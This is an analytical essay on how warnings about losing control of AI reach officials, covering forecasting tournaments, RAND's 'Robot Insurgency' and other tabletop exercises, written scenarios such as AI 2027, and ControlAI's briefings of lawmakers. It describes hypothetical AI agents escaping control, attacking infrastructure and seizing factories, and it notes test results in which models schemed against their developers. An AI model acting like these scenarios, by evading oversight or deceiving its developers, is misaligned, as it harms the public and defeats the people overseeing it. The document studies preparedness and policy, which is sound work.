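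A minister who spends nothing on preventing loss of control of AI is treating the risk as too small to matter, even if nobody has written down a probability. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) makes a related point about a *Nature* editorial that dismissed warnings of AI catastrophe as fearmongering. The article argues that dismissing them with such certainty also requires expertise, and that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low.

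Numbers also let other people spot mistakes in a person's reasoning that words such as "remote" and "unlikely" would hide, as Hickman's own example shows. One person in it puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Hickman suggests that this person might raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happens. That is too high, because even if every route to catastrophe began with such an attack, the estimate could rise only a hundredfold, to one in 10,000.

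Hickman's other evidence comes from Metaculus. On 15 December 2021 its forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure rose to 45% in late January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and to 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. An official could follow the danger more easily from those figures than from the press, which was printing confident predictions that Russia would not invade. But this is one successful forecast about a kind of event with many precedents, so it is weak evidence that forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction.

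*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a compromise. Its title refers to "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. It describes a six-sided die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, which CSET calls "belief", and could be as high as four in six, which it calls "plausibility".

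An analyst who reported both ends of the range would show how much is unknown, which a single percentage can hide. But for loss of control, the range might be as hard to use as the spread of expert opinion in the International AI Safety Report, which runs from "implausible" to "likely". The range would be more useful if analysts also listed which test results would narrow it.

### Whether argument closes the gap

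A long, well-run debate should reduce disagreement about AI if people disagree because they haven't heard each other's evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute held such a debate between June and October 2022 with 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other participants' forecasts.

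At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher. Few participants had changed their minds.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups did poorly on AI, especially the superforecasters, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than the forecasters had expected. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that superforecasters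 gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%.

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone using the tournament's numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates. That now looks like bad advice on the speed of AI progress. This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction, because a person can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong that it will kill everyone. Someone who always expects rapid progress will also appear to have good judgment whenever progress is rapid.

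In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI. The 11 "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They read each other's material, argued at length and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved far towards the other. Learning whether one of the most informative of these events had happened was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

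The two groups were much closer on a longer-term question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. So the sceptics do think AI could be harmful, but they mostly reject the idea of a sudden catastrophe this century. According to Hickman, much of the dispute came down to basic differences in worldview.

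The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so its results can't show how an official with no fixed opinion would respond to the same arguments. But the results do suggest that officials shouldn't postpone a decision hoping that experts will soon agree on a probability.

### Messages tested on the public

Most experiments on the wording of AI warnings have used members of the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and disinformation. Across three experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits.

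Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them far more in any case. This is good evidence against the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. It doesn't resolve Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint, which was about safety standards. A defence ministry has a limited number of staff and testers, so work on one risk can take resources from another even if every official still worries about both.

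The Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in 2025. People tended to think AI would worsen many things they cared about, but ranked AI itself low among their worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, used the survey and tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

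That test measured what might move citizens to act, but officials have different decisions to make. Defence ministries routinely consider mass death but are not responsible for jobs or children. A message that puts off a voter because it is frightening and remote might not put off someone who plans for nuclear war. The foundation also has an interest in finding messages that work, though its test found that the warning many people in its field care about most did worst.

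Results from the public may carry over only partly to officials. In Friedman and colleagues' 2017 experiments, officials and online volunteers generally reacted in the same direction, but using numbers lowered support for action by 0.45 points among the volunteers and by only 0.10 among the War College officials who read the same cases. An advocate who based a briefing for generals on a survey of voters could easily overestimate the briefing's effect.

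These experiments also reveal little about how the messenger affects persuasion. The estimates in the officials' cases always came from unnamed analysts, so the results don't show whether the estimates would have been more persuasive from someone who had made a personal sacrifice, such as resigning. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving officials the same paragraph about loss of control and attributing it at random to a serving intelligence analyst, an AI company's chief executive or a researcher who gave up valuable shares to speak out.

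## Scenario exercises for officials

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which players act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. The organisers can announce that the event has happened and ask the players what they would do, which avoids an argument about how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute had people argue for months about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and few changed their minds.

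Armed forces have long used scenario exercises to rehearse wars, and in the 1960s analysts used games to study nuclear disasters, so the format is respected inside defence ministries even when the subject is not taken seriously. A general who thinks losing control of AI is a fantasy can play the defence secretary in an exercise without conceding that the risk is real.

### Setting likelihood aside

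In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to temporarily stop looking for the most likely future and consider several, some of them extreme, by asking "What if they occurred?" In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) chose a similar standard, "*plausibility*, not *certainty*".

Officials have to consider probability again when they decide whether to fund a response. Suppose a plan costs $20 million and would reduce the damage from an AI-driven attack by $50 billion. It is worth funding if the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 2,500, so an official who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 20% can both vote for it. They couldn't avoid arguing about the probability if a proposal cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

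The White House used the same approach in 2022. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had officials from several agencies plan for possible outcomes of an AI arms race with China, including the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Edouard Harris remembers strong resistance to printing the word "AGI" in his government-funded study around that time. Perhaps officials found it easier to plan for AGI as a possibility than to accept a forecast that it would arrive.

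### An attack without a culprit

RAND runs the largest public series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI". It adapted the format from one it developed in the early 1990s for nuclear crises. By October 2025 it had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with about 13 players in each. On its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Girven, a RAND researcher involved in the exercises, described their goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

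The scenario closest to the warnings about loss of control is "Robot Insurgency", which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025 and describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). Michael Vermeer, a co-author, also led RAND's extinction study. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

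In the first turn, the players learn that someone has attacked networked machines across the United States, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so a wrong guess early on could rule out the right response later.

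Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

### The second week

A week later in the game, the players receive confirmation that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

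In every session, the players wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Such weapons would presumably also destroy much of what the players were trying to protect. Every group thought the response would need international cooperation, including with China, and wished that a private channel for discussing rogue AI already existed. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks this cooperation would rely on.

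Two groups discussed how the public should be involved. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. The players did not settle this, but they agreed that the government would need a message ready.

The players lacked basic information, such as whether more attacks were coming, which machines the government could shut down separately, and what a shutdown would do to the economy. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they had to fall back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted an analysis of the AI's psychology, which suggests that officials want to know a system's intent before they act, even when they can't infer it from speeches or past conduct.

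Above all, the players wanted the United States to have a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan in place before any such crisis. Smith and colleagues expect the government to make most of its AGI policy in reaction to crises, because the effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They don't report what each group finally recommended to the president or how many players agreed.

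### Who was in the room

RAND's summary of the participants combines serving and former officials:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth session. When Smith and colleagues write that players in all four sessions wanted something, one of those sessions had eleven analysts and one person from government. RAND also favoured people who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so the exercises, like the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, provide little evidence about how an uninterested official would react.

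Former officials have the advantage as players of knowing how such a committee runs, and they can speak more freely than someone whose department will have to defend the position later. But they may not know about plans written since they left, many of which are secret. If a retired deputy secretary says that the government has no way to shut down a fleet of robots, that is a good reason to ask the departments concerned, whose answer would be much better evidence.

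RAND and its partners recruited more senior players for a later series in Europe. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet ministers in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals launch large-scale cyberattacks using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has funded. Then a rival model appears that has the same abilities and few safeguards, and that anyone can download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helps.

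The ministers had to consider acting against a company their state had publicly supported, and they depended on that company's account of how dangerous its model was. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The American survey respondents had complained about the same dependence on companies and lack of thresholds. The exercise shows these problems slowing down real officials, but it doesn't show how they would handle an AI that nobody controlled, because the scenario was about misuse.

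### The same facts, opposite advice

Players given the same scenario can recommend different policies. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) told six groups that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

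These players had skipped the question of whether AGI would arrive, but they still disagreed about how dangerous it would be and how long its first owner would stay ahead. Both of those are forecasts, so an exercise that gets officials past one argument about probability can soon lead them into another.

Exercises about misuse seem to lead more easily to ordinary policy. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten sessions with 119 participants for *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, using a scenario in which a virus designed with AI is accidentally released. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which health departments already want for natural outbreaks.

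### Five futures in Ottawa

A group that works through only one scenario can easily start to treat it as the expected future. A workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 reduced this problem by presenting five scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended the one-day event, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

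The organisers built the scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the front:

| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops improving | Misuse | Encourage adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
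| Several controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to stop anyone building it |

The table shows officials which policies depend on which beliefs. Cyber defences would be useful in nearly every row, while an international ban is meant for the last. RAND's two-hour format explores a single crisis in more depth but doesn't give players this comparison.

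The choice of scenarios still influences the result. Three of the five include superintelligence, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that they picked scenarios that would illuminate neglected risks. Someone who counted scenarios might conclude that superintelligence by 2030 was more likely than not, which the organisers never claimed. Their published recommendations go as far as preventing anyone from building AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota drew on background literature as well as the discussion, and state that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of all participants, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence that Canadian intelligence officials want a ban.

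### A game that frightened its designers

In the game "Intelligence Rising", four competing teams usually represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort, in secret if it likes. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

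In the games, companies generally told governments they were putting safety first but neglected it in private. Teams often stole each other's AI models or research secrets. When one bloc was about to win the AI race, the other often used military force to stop it. Rivals cooperated in almost all the games that went well.

These patterns could reflect real incentives, or just the game's rules and the moderator's decisions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris, played by former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That judgement may well be sound, but it came from the moderator, so the game provides no independent evidence for it.

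The study draws on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in records for only 17 of the 43 games. They report that running the game made them considerably more worried about a war over AI. Because they also decided the outcomes, their worry may partly reflect their own assumptions, although the players made their own choices and some of these must have been surprising.

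The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, partly so that players would conclude that progress might outpace their own expectations. Real progress turned out to be closer to the game's pace than to the designers' forecasts. The designers were unusually lucky with a slanted premise, and an official who played in 2020 could not have known it would prove accurate.

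Few serving officials seem to have played. The list of groups includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students, but has no category for government. Another five games took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom already worry about AI. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Ross Gruetzemacher said he would like to show the game to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration.

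### Scenarios on paper

A written scenario is cheaper than an exercise and can reach people who would never give up an afternoon to take part in one. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues wrote three such scenarios: a loss of control over AI, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and a public model that helps someone make a biological weapon. For each, they ask how the US government would detect the threat and how it could prevent or respond to it.

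In the first story, a company that fears its competitors hands most of its AI research over to an AI system as a result. Its staff gradually stop understanding the work. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to call. Officials have heard of the danger but rank it below China and misuse. Once the government learns what is happening, it has about 48 hours to halt the work, secure the model and gather experts. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with AI researchers, a hotline staffed by people who would understand such a call, agreed triggers for emergency plans, and drills.

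They concede that their particular account of an AI takeover "seems quite unlikely", so it is a poor argument for any measure that would work only if events followed that plot. The case for the hotline still holds, because a hotline would help in many versions of the story.

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and it reached a much larger audience. It gives a month-by-month account of a race between an American company and China, with two endings that start from roughly the same premises. AI kills nearly everyone in one, and the other is more hopeful. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

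US Vice President JD Vance told the journalist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo earlier that month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance turned straight to the race with China, which could discourage people who wanted the story to build support for a pause. But three months earlier he had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and now he treated a pause as a real option with a serious drawback. The exchange shows that a long and alarming story can reach the top of a government, but not that it changed his mind. The plot includes both a race with China and a loss of control, so a reader can take either one as the lesson.

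### Novelists in the defence ministry

Some defence ministries pay for science fiction, although JASON treated the popularity of AI catastrophe in the genre as a reason to doubt the idea. In 2019 France announced its Red Team, a group of about ten writers and illustrators who worked with scientists and officers to imagine threats between 2030 and 2060. In one of their stories, pirates from a nation formed by people displaced by climate change attack a space elevator in French Guiana. The ministry published some of the stories and kept others secret. In 2023 Britain's defence laboratory published a collection of short stories it had commissioned from Peter Singer and August Cole about new technology.

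The purpose of scenario exercises is close to the 9/11 Commission's idea of making imagination routine. Novelists can imagine events that have no precedent, and they are good at working out how people would behave in a strange situation. But they need conflict and a plot, so they may neglect dangers that develop slowly and have no villain.

The best-known example of fiction leading to policy began in June 1983, when Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his top general whether that could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought, and Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. The Pentagon could answer Reagan's question by inspecting its own computers. Officials who ask the same question about *AI 2027* can inspect today's models, but not the ones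 in the story.

### Gaps that exercises find

Exercises are good at finding gaps in authority, information and plans. A player may ask who can order a particular action, for example, and find that nobody can answer. Britain's experience with pandemics suggests that finding such gaps does not ensure they are fixed. In October 2016, officials rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient. Many of the weaknesses remained when Covid-19 arrived in 2020.

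The official Covid-19 inquiry later concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because planners had concentrated on influenza. AI exercises could also prepare officials for the wrong kind of event. Nearly all of them begin with a sudden crisis, because that is when a cabinet committee meets. If people lose control by gradually handing decisions to AI, as in the second Ottawa scenario, there may never be a crisis that prompts the committee to meet.

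### Does playing make it seem likelier?

Finding gaps in an exercise doesn't show how likely the crisis is. Players in a RAND exercise about an alien landing would find at least as many. "Robot Insurgency" was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and no such attack occurred, but that doesn't count against the exercise because it was not a forecast.

People may still leave an exercise with a higher estimate of how likely its scenario is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to judge the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second, although both events together can't be more likely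 than the suspension alone. Another psychologist, John Carroll, found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 election thought his victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

Spending an hour picturing an event would raise an official's estimate of its likelihood, whether that estimate was too low or already right. Defenders of exercises could argue that the increase corrects a mistake, because officials start out too low when they find the event hard to picture. That may be true of some officials, but nobody running the session can tell them from those who had it right.

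Few organisers measure the effect of these exercises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that players' beliefs changed a lot, but were still preparing a study with surveys and interviews. A basic check can be simple. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people at the Harvard event on AI risk answered the same questions before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. If officials react in the same way, those who are new to AI will be the easiest to persuade, whether or not the scenario justifies a change of view.

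That survey had no comparison group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. RAND could run a better test in its existing sessions by assigning officials at random to "Robot Insurgency" or "Viral Uplift". It could ask all of them to estimate the probability of both crises before the exercise, just after it and six months later. Neither group would have new evidence that its crisis was coming, so if each raised its estimate mainly for the crisis it had played, the exercise itself would probably be the cause.

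## Reports from people who brief lawmakers

Campaigners who brief lawmakers see how politicians respond to warnings like those used in exercises when their own reputations are at stake. Players in an exercise know the crisis is invented, and nobody asks them to defend their advice in public afterwards. The fullest account comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes meetings she held as one of its policy advisers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About one in three of the UK parliamentarians she met publicly supported a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI.

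Her later update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, raises the count to 140 introductory briefings and over 100 supporters by February 2026. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the campaign had more than 125 supporters by late July. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, so it has clearly learned how to get signatures, but it is harder to tell how far the signatures reflect lawmakers' beliefs.

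### What the listeners knew

Just over a third of the first 70 parliamentarians were MPs, and a similar share sat in the House of Lords. The rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez judged 80–85% of them to be only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. That is one person's impression, but it fits the 2023 poll in which only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for society.

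An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". People in this position can't check a claim about superintelligence themselves, so they have to judge it by who is making it. ControlAI designed its briefings around that.

### A sentence with famous signatures

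García Martínez begins her briefings with a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. If she began by saying herself that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove an outlandish claim with no authority of her own.

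She hands over the list of signatories and explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. She also points out Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three leading AI companies. Some listeners scan the page and remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She then asks what could be worrying all these people, and explains how companies develop advanced AI.

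The list of signatories gives MPs an easier claim to judge, because anyone can check in a minute whether the people building AI have said it might kill everyone, while no MP can check whether it will. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the center's staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. It lists authors of standard AI textbooks and the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio.

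The company leaders add something different, because businesses rarely announce that their product could kill their customers. The statement also made it safer for others to speak. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. A researcher who feared ridicule in April 2023 could point in June to the signatories, whom O'Brien described for the Associated Press as hundreds of leading figures.

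The statement is 22 words long and gives no probability, date, cause or remedy, which made it easy to sign. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 could sign it in good conscience, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. An MP can infer from the names that the signatories consider the risk worth a lot of effort, but not that they consider it likely.

The MP also doesn't learn who refused to sign. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. A list of hundreds of signatories can't show what most researchers think. Katja Grace's survey of researchers is better evidence of that, despite its low response rate.

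Some of the names are also less relevant than others. The three Turing Award winners counted in the 2023 press release include Martin Hellman, who won for cryptography. ControlAI introduces the signatories as "Nobel Prize winners", a phrase that does not appear in the press release. Hinton and Hassabis won their Nobel prizes in October 2024, for work on neural networks and protein structure. The label is accurate, but neither prize was for judging the dangers of AI. The remarks about Gates suggest that some of the persuasion comes from fame.

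### Ministers, aircraft and medicines

On loss of control, García Martínez cites official sources, including the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a speech by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs. Because Kyle was a minister, a cautious backbencher can repeat his words at little risk.

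These sources overlap. Kyle was citing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Bengio also helped write the Singapore Consensus and signed the 2023 statement, so a listener who counts four separate authorities may be counting him several times. Kyle was also describing how bad a loss of control would be, not how likely.

García Martínez also brings polls and newspaper articles. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before release. Parliamentarians often ask to keep the articles. Polls and press coverage can show that voters are interested, which matters to politicians, but they are not evidence about the danger.

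She next compares AI with other risky industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load. Drug companies have to complete trials before they sell a medicine, and a regulator has to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is comparable, she argues, its developers should meet similar standards. Anyone who rejects this has to argue either that the existing standards are too strict or that AI is different.

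Aviation regulators can learn from a century of crashes, and drug regulators can count how many patients recover, but nobody has a test that could certify a superintelligent system as controllable. ControlAI would answer that the lack of a test is a reason not to build such a system. A lawmaker can also accept the comparison with aviation and drugs without any view on extinction. Khlaaf and Myers West, who think extinction warnings have weakened safety standards, also want developers to meet the standards of established engineering.

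### Starting from what people know

ControlAI tries to avoid words such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" and to explain each idea before relying on it. García Martínez starts with ordinary software, which engineers write line by line. She tells lawmakers that AI is "grown, not built" because developers feed data to a neural network, which learns patterns that nobody wrote down. She quotes Amodei's guess that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. Companies are now building agents that act with little supervision. In tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, some models schemed against their developers.

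García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to hear that no engineer programs such behaviour. The explanation is sound up to this point. Experts dispute the next step, from a laboratory test to a superintelligence that escapes control, and a 45-minute briefing leaves little time to discuss it. Farmers grew wheat for thousands of years without understanding genetics, so not understanding how something works doesn't by itself make it dangerous.

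She also looks for unspoken assumptions. One parliamentarian told her that if an AI system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" She suggests asking people who say this whether boards always prevent harm. Other listeners assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, much as the US Chamber of Commerce did in 2016. She explains that it only has to work out that its developer's intended strategy isn't the best one for its own goals.

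Another parliamentarian stopped her halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier. Clarke and Eddy's checklist for finding true warnings also includes whether a response is available, and officials who don't know of one have an easy reason to move on to something else.

### Signatures as a test of sincerity

Parliamentarians are polite, and hardly any will tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. So García Martínez pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as introducing a colleague or offering to host an event. She most values a signature on ControlAI's own statement.

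Some MPs and staff told ControlAI, when it first showed them the statement, that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is good evidence that a warning can now use the word and still win support at Westminster. It doesn't show that the word helped, because ControlAI did not offer a milder text to a comparable group.

The wording also lets people sign for different reasons. It opens by reporting that Nobel winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is an accurate report even if they are wrong about the risk. It then claims directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep a promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing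 from party policy.

Signing also became easier over time. The first supporters were the hardest to win because they had no colleagues to point to. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing others, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. A campaign should grow this way, but the hundredth signature is weaker evidence of conviction than the first, since an MP might sign mainly because a respected friend had.

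### Do companies warn in order to sell?

Some parliamentarians tell García Martínez that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, since a system that could end the world also sounds powerful enough to transform a business. Some critics add that a company might welcome strict rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

Suppose an MP thinks there is a 50% chance that a company leader really believes AI could cause extinction, and that a leader who believes it has an 80% chance of signing the 2023 statement. If a leader who doesn't believe it has only a 10% chance of signing, a signature should raise the MP's estimate to 89%. If that chance is 60% because the warning is good advertising, the estimate should rise only to 57%. The advertising objection therefore makes a signature much weaker evidence of sincerity, though it still counts slightly in the leader's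 favor.

García Martínez replies that people with no product to sell give the same warning. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. She adds that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out, and that several members of OpenAI's safety teams resigned after losing trust in the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI then said it would let former staff keep their vested shares. His refusal is still evidence that he was sincere, because at the time he expected to lose the money. The other resignations are less clear evidence, since someone can lose trust in an employer without expecting human extinction.

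The timing of some warnings also counts against the idea that companies invented them to sell products. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The industry's political spending doesn't fit the idea well either. García Martínez cites two campaign funds, with up to $200 million from technology companies and investors, that aim to unseat American politicians who don't seem supportive enough of AI development. But a company could advertise the power of its technology while opposing regulation, and the companies that warn are not always the ones that pay for such campaigns.

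García Martínez's reply therefore weakens the claim that the warning is only a sales pitch, though it doesn't show that the warning is right. It also leaves ControlAI in a slightly awkward position, because the names that surprise listeners most are those of the executives, whose motives listeners have most reason to doubt.

### Whether to say "extinction" first

In 2023, many people working on AI policy in Washington thought that blunt talk of extinction would make them lose their credibility. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Akash and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings Akash held with congressional staff that May and June. Akash worked at the Center for AI Safety and had helped draft its statement. One fairly prominent person in the field told him not to hold the meetings.

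He talked about "global security risks" and listed loss of control among other dangers, rarely as his main point. He had expected staff to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most were open-minded and some were already worried about something like Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. He concluded that he should have emphasized loss of control more. In a later comment under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, he wrote that it was also important to explain how AI could automate AI research, and that there was now more interest in such subjects.

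The two approaches are more similar than they look, since neither opens with a bare claim about extinction. ControlAI opens by citing other people's statement about it. García Martínez defends plain speaking as a matter of honesty, arguing that someone who believes humanity could die out doesn't help lawmakers by hiding that belief, and that lawmakers will stop trusting an adviser who tells each of them something different. This is a strong argument for mentioning extinction, but it doesn't show that advisers should start with it.

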